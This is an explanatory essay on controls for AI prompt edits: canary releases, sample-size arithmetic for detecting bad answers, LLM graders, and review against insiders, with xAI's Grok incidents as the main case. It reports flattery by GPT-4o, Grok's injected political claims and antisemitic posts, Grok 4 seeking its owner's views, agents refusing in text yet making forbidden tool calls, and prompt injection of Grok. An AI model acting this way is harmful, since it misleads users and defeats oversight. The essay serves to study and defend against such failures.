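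Anthropic promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for risky changes after its length limit made Claude Code worse. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI systems used inside companies. A canary release receives perhaps a tenth of live requests, with automatic rollback, because a fix can do well on a curated test set and still fail on the unusual documents that real users send.

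*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes releasing new filters against attacks on language models over several days to weeks. A new filter starts in shadow mode, where it checks live requests without blocking any, and customers then move to it gradually. For system prompts, *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) recommends keeping versions and running regression tests, which repeat a fixed set of tests after every change. That advice is based on a study of prompts from four community collections. Those prompts consisted mostly of operational detail, such as tool instructions and formatting rules.

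It is easier to find companies acting on the opposing view than defending it in print. OpenAI came closest to defending it in its account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, where it wrote that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use, but that "we'll keep moving quickly to fix issues". It also promised stricter checks before launches, so it holds this view only in part. Companies that sell prompt-management tools have a commercial interest in the view, since a main attraction of these tools is that staff can edit a prompt without releasing new code.

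A quick reversal helps only after somebody has noticed the fault, so the disagreement depends largely on how long that takes.

### How many answers someone has to check

CrowdStrike's bad file crashed a machine at its next named-pipe event, so testing it on one machine would very probably have exposed it, as Delta alleges. The crash made the failure obvious, but after a bad prompt edit, the model still writes fluent answers and the server records each request as a success.

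Ordinary alarms are poor at detecting wrong answers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm at Microsoft that goes off when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, and a wrong answer does not count as a failed call. Among the incidents it studied in Microsoft's cloud from June 2020 to February 2024, people rather than alarms reported 38.3% of those involving generative AI, compared with 13.7% for other services. In 14.5% of the severe generative AI incidents, the service returned a bad result without any error. Most of these were poor answers, and the rest were faults in content filters. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and the data are old for this field, so the gap may have narrowed since.

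If a prompt edit spoils 1% of answers at random, someone who checks 100 answers has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one bad one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Checking 300 answers raises the chance to about 95%. This is the rule of three again, since 3/300 is 1%.

But one bad answer proves little, because the old prompt produced some too. The company has to compare the rate of bad answers in the canary with the rate in a control group that still has the old prompt. If those rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of answers needed in each group is roughly

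*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of harmless edits, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate, the company needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,100 answers in each group. Larger faults take far fewer answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

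| Rise in the rate of bad answers | Answers per group, with a perfect grader | Answers per group, with a grader that catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones |
|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 20% | about 70 | about 210 |
| From 5% to 10% | about 430 | about 1,650 |
| From 5% to 6% | about 8,100 | about 38,000 |

A company needs fewer answers to detect a rise if it already knows its normal rate precisely. For a fixed baseline of 5%, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) calculates that detecting a rise of five percentage points takes 185 items and detecting a rise of three takes 477. A live service rarely has a fixed baseline, so it needs a control group.

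A service with a million requests a day could collect 8,100 answers from a 5% canary in about four hours. A company with 1,000 requests a day would get only 50 canary answers daily. Comparing them with the much larger control group would reduce the number it needs to about 4,600, but collecting that many would still take three months. The same canary would detect a rise from 5% to 20% in little more than a day. A small company can therefore use a canary to catch gross faults, but it has to look for subtler ones with stored questions.

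All of this assumes that bad answers are spread evenly. Suppose an edit spoils half of the answers about one subject, such as drug doses, which makes up 0.2% of requests. The overall fault rate is then 0.1%, and 300 randomly chosen answers would include a bad one only 26% of the time. Ten answers about drug doses would include a bad one 99.9% of the time. This is why it helps to test slices, groups of related questions on which a model should do uniformly well or badly. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which slices to rerun after a change, follows earlier researchers who argued that a single failed case is too little evidence about such a system and an overall average hides too much. A canary drawn at random can't replace these tests for rare subjects.

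Measuring many things at once also produces false alarms. If a company compares the canary with the control group on 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, a harmless edit will set off at least one alarm 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A stricter threshold for each measure solves this problem, but the company then needs more answers to detect a bad edit.

### What the arithmetic assumes about the grader

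Comparing two groups of 8,100 answers means grading 16,200. At a minute each, that would take 270 hours, so companies usually have another language model do it. The figure of 8,100 holds only if this grader never makes a mistake.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) models an imperfect grader by the share of true cases it catches and the share of other cases it wrongly flags. The last column of the table uses invented values of 80% and 10% for these shares. With those values, the grader would report a true rate of 5% as 13.5% and a true rate of 6% as 14.2%. The difference shrinks from 1 point to 0.7 and the noise grows, so the company needs nearly five times as many answers to tell these rates apart. The simpler test of looking for one bad answer no longer works, because among 100 answers with a 1% fault rate, the grader would raise about ten false alarms and find, on average, less than one real fault.

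Grading more answers compensates for a grader's random mistakes, but not for its bias toward one prompt's style. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites earlier findings that LLM graders prefer long and confident answers. Such a grader would give lower scores after a length limit was added, even if every shorter answer were correct, and higher scores after an edit that made the model ramble.

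Arawjo also found that statistical tests run directly on a model's grades too often find differences that don't exist. For many common measures of agreement, the risk was greatest when the model agreed with people almost perfectly. One likely reason is that when a model's grades have little random noise, even a tiny bias looks significant. Having people grade a small sample too makes it possible to estimate the model's bias and correct the result. According to Arawjo, neither Weights & Biases Weave nor promptfoo, two industry tools for testing AI applications, measured uncertainty at the time. A team using them would have seen two averages without knowing whether chance could explain the gap.

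How far people and automatic graders agree depends on the task. They agree closely when the correct answer is known and the grader only has to recognise it in different words. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used an automatic grader to sort responses into six kinds, such as refusing, asking for clarification and offering safer help. A human checker agreed with the grader on 72 of 105 responses, or 68.6%. Judging flattery and unhelpful brevity is closer to this sorting task, because there is no answer key for them.

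Even a perfect grader detects only the problems the company sets it to check for, and OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o measured whether users liked it. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and that trial over the expert testers' doubts.

Some warning signs can be counted without anyone judging which answers are good. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the program had shifted from researching first to editing first, and her description largely matched what Anthropic later confirmed. A company could compare how often its assistant reads before it edits in the canary and control groups, and a large shift would be visible.

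### How far a small edit moves a model

Whether all this checking is worthwhile depends partly on how much a small edit can do. The strongest evidence that models are steady comes from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 differently worded templates. It scored the answers by rigid rules and again with another model as grader. Under the rigid rules, one model, Gemma 2, scored between 25% and 90% on a set of science questions, depending on the template. With the model as grader, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. Most of the apparent instability came from correct answers in a format the rules didn't recognise.

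A steady average can hide changes in individual answers, though. When people checked a sample of 300 questions from the same study, they found that 27% had answers that were right under some templates and wrong under others, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

These templates also reworded a request without adding a new instruction. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that rewording the questions themselves cut the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 percentage points. But edits to a system prompt usually tell the model to do something new.

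In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested such edits on two small models, with 30 cases per task. The most striking result came from adding general rules of good practice to the user's prompt for Qwen 2.5. Its score rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 on extracting data from text into a strict format, but fell from 26 to 9 on answering questions from supplied documents with citations. The other model's score on the document task rose slightly with the same rules, from 19 to 22. One person wrote the prompts and the tests, and each case ran once, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, but a fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance.

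A 30-case test is small enough to run after every edit, and it would catch a fall like that. It would not catch Anthropic's 3% drop, because one case out of 30 is 3.3 percentage points. If, for illustration, the pass rate fell from 70% to 67%, telling the two prompts apart would take about 3,800 tasks for each. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce that number, because differences in task difficulty would cancel out.

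Gupta and Tanwisuth looked at safety instructions. They gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, producing 2.4 million responses, and separated two effects with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. One effect is discriminability, *d*′, which measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The other is the criterion, *c*, which is lower when the model is more willing to refuse anything. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests refused, *F* is the share of safe requests refused, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

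*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Replacing a vague safety instruction with an explicit one that also told the model what to do when unsure left *d*′ almost unchanged, at 2.36 before and 2.41 after, but lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363. For a typical model, those averages correspond to refusing 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones before the change, and 80% and 5.8% after. The clearer instruction made the model refuse more of both kinds of request without making it noticeably better at telling them apart.

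An edit that makes a model more willing to answer dangerous questions will usually make it refuse fewer harmless ones too, so a company can look for such edits during a staged rollout by counting those refusals. Distinguishing a refusal rate of 4.6% from one of 5.8% takes about 5,000 harmless requests in each group. Many of the harmless questions in the study were designed to look dangerous, so ordinary traffic would show a smaller change. The results for the three newest commercial models are rougher because those models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests per prompt, compared with 850 for the others.

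Prompt edits that look trivial to a reviewer may have the largest effects. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares how different prompts change the internal calculations of 17 models. Instructions about persona or format (Claude Code's length limit was a format instruction) changed these calculations deeply, while safety instructions barely changed them. Prompts with deeper effects also changed behaviour more.

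Users of a model face the same problem when the company behind it changes something. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual test in which newer versions of Claude broke output formats in ways that an overall correctness score would have missed. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a safety check. The cause might be an unannounced change on the server or the model's normal randomness, and a single repeat isn't enough to tell which.

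### What a fast reversal leaves behind

CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already crashed stayed down until somebody repaired them. When a company restores an old prompt on its own servers, the change applies from the next request on every device, and no device needs repair. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing the prompt because that change would take effect quickly.

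Some prompts are harder to restore. Anthropic removed the length limit in a new version of Claude Code, so copies that had not updated presumably still had the limit. Restoring a prompt also leaves earlier answers in a conversation, and the model rereads them with each new message.

Undoing a bad change usually takes up a small part of the time that users are exposed to it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day and an edit to its prompt spoils an extra 1% of the answers, or 10,000 a day. If staff notice after four days, which is how long the length limit lasted, users have received 40,000 extra bad answers. They receive about 35 more during the five minutes it takes to restore the old prompt. Noticing the problem a day earlier would prevent 10,000 bad answers, far more than a faster reversal could.

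If the same edit had stayed in a 5% canary for those four days, 2,000 bad answers would have reached users. But the canary prevents the other 38,000 only if someone notices the fault before the rollout continues, and complaints are a poor way to detect it. If one bad answer in a thousand leads to a complaint, the full release would produce ten complaints a day and the canary one every two days. A company that relies on complaints would probably see none during a one-day wait and then send the edit to everyone. Recording which version each complaint concerns would help, but the company would still need other measurements to get much from the canary.

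Restoring a prompt doesn't undo what people have already done on the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The prompt edit on Sunday night would not have helped someone who had left a job on Saturday with the flattering GPT-4o's encouragement.

AI agents, which act through tools such as databases and email, leave more traces. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested how much a few sentences at the end of a system prompt changed six models' use of simulated tools in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. One ending told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. Another told it to call tools proactively, because it is better to have data and not need it than to miss something. A third version of the prompt had no added ending.

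The researchers counted a run as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. The share of safe runs differed between the best and worst of the three prompts by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected. A product team might add a sentence like the proactive ending to make an assistant more helpful. Most of the requests were attempts to get the model to break the rules, so ordinary users would trigger fewer forbidden calls, but the agent would still be easier to misuse.

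Checking the agent's text would not have been enough. Even with the cautious ending, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in its text but still made the forbidden call. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted such calls just as often.

These results support treating edits that change only the tone of answers differently from edits that could change which actions an agent takes. For a tone edit, a company that measures tone well can reasonably rely on a short canary release and a fast reversal. Reversal repairs little when an edit changes an agent's actions, because restoring the old prompt won't undo a payment or recover a deleted file. An edit that could do this needs a trial with simulated tools before any real user gets it, and a separate program that blocks the worst actions regardless of the prompt.

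Shadow mode is less useful for agents than for filters. A company can run an old filter and a new one on the same requests and read only the cases where they disagree. With an agent, the first different action changes everything that follows, so a shadow copy that can't carry out its actions soon diverges from what would have happened. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends an offline check, then copied traffic, then a canary, before fully releasing new weights, serving software or hardware. In those cases, the old and new versions are supposed to behave alike. A prompt edit is usually meant to change the behaviour, so the company also has to decide which differences it wanted.

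### The records that would settle it

According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), researchers have given little formal attention to how well canaries work for model releases when the incoming data are also changing. Researchers can't measure this from published postmortems, because those describe only changes that went wrong.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports that, over four weeks, an automatic check judged 38 test runs of an AI application, passing 36 and flagging 2 for rollback. Both flagged runs came at the very start, when too few answers cited evidence. To judge how well the check works, we would also need to know how many of the 36 later proved faulty.

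A useful record from a large AI company would list every change to a prompt, filter or routing rule over a year, including the harmless ones. It would give the size and length of each stage, the measurement that stopped any halted rollout, the number of false alarms, and the faults found only after full release. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably have much of this in their logs. The case for stages would be strong if most faults turned up in the canary, but if nearly all of them turned up weeks later in complaints, the stages would have delayed releases and caught little.

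A company could also run an experiment. It would randomly assign edits that had passed the same tests to a staged or an immediate release, then count the bad answers that reached users before each fault was fixed. If it made 400 edits in a year and 5% were bad, each group would have about ten bad edits, enough to detect a large difference but not a modest one. Few companies would want to choose at random which changes to their agents' instructions go to everyone at once.

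Replaying old mistakes would be a safer and quicker test. Anthropic could reapply the length limit to copied coding tasks, and OpenAI could run the flattering GPT-4o on copied conversations, without showing users the results or telling the staff who watch the measurements. Each company would learn whether its current monitoring raises an alarm within the normal waiting period, and how large the canary group must be for that to happen. It could then publish the share of known bad changes it caught and the share of harmless ones it stopped by mistake.

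## Whether controls against mistakes also stop an insider

Most engineers want to know when their changes are faulty, so they welcome a colleague's review or an alarm from a canary. Someone making a change that the company would refuse wants to avoid both. Checks that catch mistakes may therefore fail against an insider, meaning someone who uses the system access their job gives them for something the company hasn't approved. Insiders include saboteurs and people who are sure they are helping.

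CrowdStrike's staff caused the July 2024 outage without breaking any rules. Meyers told the House Committee on Homeland Security that it "was not a lack of following the process". The rules let staff send content to everyone at once, so the remedy was to change them. In May 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that an unauthorised edit had altered its chatbot, Grok, and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Somebody had already got round a required review, so another rule requiring review would have been just as easy to ignore.

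The same controls matter against outside attackers, because an intruder who steals an employee's login can do whatever that employee can. Meyers's written statement listed insider threats and identity-based attacks among the techniques that attackers increasingly use to avoid detection. Representative Mark Green reminded the hearing that Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, had called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us".

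### An instruction to ignore sources

Grok answers questions on its own website and in public replies on X, Musk's social network. In February 2025, within a week of Grok 3's release, users asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. A setting that displays the model's reasoning revealed an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Reason (2025). Grok still called Musk a "notable contender".

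Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who ran its engineering, confirmed the edit on Sunday 23 February. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin added that the employee used to work at OpenAI and that Musk "was not involved at any point". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. The company did not say when the employee had added it, but if that was after Grok 3 came out, it lasted a week at most. When Euronews (2025) asked Grok the same question afterwards, it answered "Elon Musk".

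Babuschkin thought the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts. That did help, since users found the instruction and the company reversed it quickly. But a colleague could have found it before any user did. Babuschkin also wished the employee had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change", which suggests that in February one person at xAI could change the prompt without approval.

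### The edit of 14 May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, the change instructed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Musk has promoted these claims, and the South African government denies them.

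Users noticed because the replies made no sense. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, was the first to document them, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and Grok replied about white farmers. She told the Associated Press (carried in Newsday, 2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the response and "made a mistake", so it came up far more often than intended.

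If Golbeck was right, people noticed the edit because its author was careless. If the instruction had worked as intended, it would have affected only conversations about South Africa, where users would have had more trouble telling its effects from the model's ordinary answers.

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the episode lasted several hours. xAI fixed the bot the same day but did not explain the incident until late Thursday, nearly two days after the edit. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also promised extra checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a round-the-clock monitoring team.

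xAI did not name the person, publish the instruction or explain how the edit got past review. When users asked, Grok produced replies blaming a "rogue employee", but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its prompt.

### The posts of July 2025

xAI described the next failure as a mistake. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to code upstream of the X bot restored old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

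Engineers tested the old instructions piece by piece to find the harmful ones. One was to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging, and another was to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. In a thread with hateful posts, Grok therefore wrote hateful replies too. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt.

The round-the-clock team that xAI had promised in May seems to have helped little. The company said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the bot kept running until about 3 p.m., 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after staff knew. xAI's first statement also credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025).

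Publishing Grok's prompts helped even less. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the published history. He called the manual process for updating that history inadequate and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically.

Another edit was public. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts followed within days. xAI blamed the old lines, but the old lines and the new one may both have contributed. Anyone could read the new line before the posts appeared, but publishing the instructions doesn't stop the company from making an edit it wants.

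### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI was still publishing prompts in November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits it with regularly releasing the full text for several products. Anthropic published prompts for Claude's website and apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading models, so on this measure xAI did better than most of its competitors.

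xAI then seems to have stopped publishing its prompts. According to a copy from the end of May 2026 of SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks GitHub projects, xAI's collection was last updated six months earlier. The prompts may not have changed in that time, but xAI had edited them at least three times in July 2025 alone. This evidence comes from a single outside tracker, and xAI may have resumed publishing since.

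Outsiders can't easily check whether xAI kept its promise of extra review. The company blamed the July 2025 posts on code, not on another unapproved edit, which is slight evidence that it closed the gap. Its safety framework, updated on 30 December (xAI, 2025), counts system prompts and filters among its safeguards, but the passages on those safeguards do not specify who must approve changes to them. The framework also omits prompts from its list of information that the company may publish.

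The framework mentions monitoring Grok's public replies and responding rapidly. In August 2026, users manipulated Grok into posting false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts soon disappeared but that xAI made no formal statement. The speed is consistent with a working monitoring team, though X's ordinary moderators could also have removed the posts.

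xAI continued to use publication as a response to scandal. In July 2026 users discovered that its programming tool could upload whole folders from their computers, including passwords, to the company's storage. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, notes that xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's code, but that he had seen no official explanation. That month Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, with a failing grade. The index covers far more than prompt edits.

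### What each control does against a deliberate change

A staged rollout would probably have caught the edit of 14 May, because anyone reading a few replies would have noticed the bot answering a dog photo with South African politics. The February instruction would have been much harder to catch this way. If one question in 10,000 (an invented figure) concerned the spread of disinformation by Musk or Trump, staff reading 300 random answers from a canary would have had about a 3% chance of seeing even one affected answer (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰).

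For prompts, by contrast, review by a second person may work better against blatant abuse than against honest mistakes, as long as the author can't skip it. Reviewers often can't predict how a harmless-looking sentence will affect a model, which is how Anthropic's length limit got through. But anyone who read the February instruction would have understood what it was for.

That condition requires software that blocks unapproved changes, as Amazon's does for code. If a company stores its system prompts in a separate tool where any engineer can edit them directly, the block on code doesn't cover the prompts. An administrator can change the approval requirement, so that change should also require two people.

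Logs help after a change has been made. xAI could date the May edit to within minutes, so it presumably had some record, which staff could also have used to see what to undo. The prospect of being identified deters people who care about their jobs more than it deters someone using a stolen login.

| Control | Against a mistake | Against a deliberate change | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
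| Staged rollout | Limits how many people a fault reaches | Limits the reach, but raises no alarm if the measurements look normal | Anyone allowed to use the emergency route |
| Second-person review | Catches faults a reader can see | Catches an edit with an obvious purpose | The author, if review is only a custom; a manager with power over the reviewer |
| Technical enforcement | Stops unreviewed work from going out by accident | Stops anyone from acting alone | Administrators of the release system, or an executive who instructs them |
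| Logs | Show what to undo | Identify the account responsible | Anyone able to alter the records; executives decide whether to act on them |
| Published prompts | Let outsiders report errors | Let outsiders see the edit, if publication is automatic | Whoever runs the publication; a chief executive can end it |

### When the chief executive wants the change

A chief executive can overrule every control in the table, directly or by giving an order. An edit is unauthorised only if the company has refused it or would refuse it, and at a company run by its founder, his wishes largely determine what it refuses. Review protects xAI from its employees, but it does little to protect Grok's users from changes the company wants.

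On 12 July 2025 Musk posted that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, according to Maginative (2025). He did not say whether anybody reviewed his attempts. Platformer noted that people had asked since soon after Grok's launch whether Musk or his lieutenants were steering its answers for political reasons. No public evidence shows that he ordered the February or May edits, and Babuschkin denied that he ordered the February one. But Golbeck's worry about how easily "the people who are in charge of these algorithms" can manipulate the truth applies to approved edits as much as to rogue ones. The investor Paul Graham worried similarly in May that those who control widely used AI systems might editorialise "on the fly".

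Requiring a second person's approval still helps a little. A chief executive who needs an engineer's approval has to tell the engineer what the edit says, and the engineer can object, resign or talk to a reporter. xAI's framework lets employees report concerns anonymously and promises protection from retaliation, but only for breaches of the framework, which is mainly about catastrophic risks. An instruction to hide criticism of Musk might not count as a breach, although the framework also promises that system prompts will tell models not to mislead users.

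Controls held by people outside the company are harder to overrule. CrowdStrike cannot override a customer's choice to delay content updates, so neither a rogue employee nor a chief executive can do so. CrowdStrike could add an override in a new version of the sensor, but customers can delay new versions too. Grok's users cannot delay a change to its prompt, because the prompt is on xAI's servers and every user gets the current version.

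Regulators could fill part of this role. The EU's code of practice asks companies to include the system prompt in their report on each model, so officials have a copy to compare with the model's later behaviour.

### What published prompts leave out

A published prompt shows only one of a system's several layers. The Decoder reported that in tests in April 2025, Grok no longer called Musk and Trump major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be adjusting the model in other ways, such as further training. When somebody called for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point". The tests don't prove manipulation, since a chatbot that searches the web can change its answers when the web changes, but readers of the prompt couldn't tell whether xAI had adjusted the model.

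A model can also favour its owner without being instructed to. In July 2025, Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought about controversial subjects. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what its maker or Musk might have said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the company then changed the system prompt. xAI published that change, but the earlier prompt would not have warned anyone of the behaviour.

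Anthropic's published prompts also have gaps. The Future of Life Institute notes that they omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use and do not cover businesses that use the models through Anthropic's API. Routing is also hidden. On 7 October 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that Musk's Grok Bot would start using other companies' models. If a routing rule can send a question to another company's model, the prompt does not explain much unless the reader knows which model answered.

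To expose a deliberate change reliably, a company would have to publish the routing rules, filters and model version along with the prompt, or show them to an auditor. It is better to show the full filters only to an auditor, because publishing them would help people who want to defeat them.

### Approval and urgent fixes

Requiring approval for every edit could delay a safety fix, and on 8 July 2025 each extra hour meant more antisemitic posts in public. But xAI had promised a team on duty at all hours, so a colleague should have been available to approve an edit even at 3:15 a.m. A half-hour wait for approval would have added about 3% to the 16 hours that the July update was live.

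Review would also ordinarily take a modest amount of time. If a team made ten prompt edits a day and each review took fifteen minutes, the reviews would take one person two and a half hours a day.

A company can reduce the delay further by letting one person on duty switch the bot off or restore the last approved prompt, while requiring two people for any new wording. Someone who misused that power could interrupt the service but couldn't add a political instruction. The restored version has to be the most recent approved one, because old text can be dangerous, and xAI had already retired the instructions that caused the damage in July 2025.
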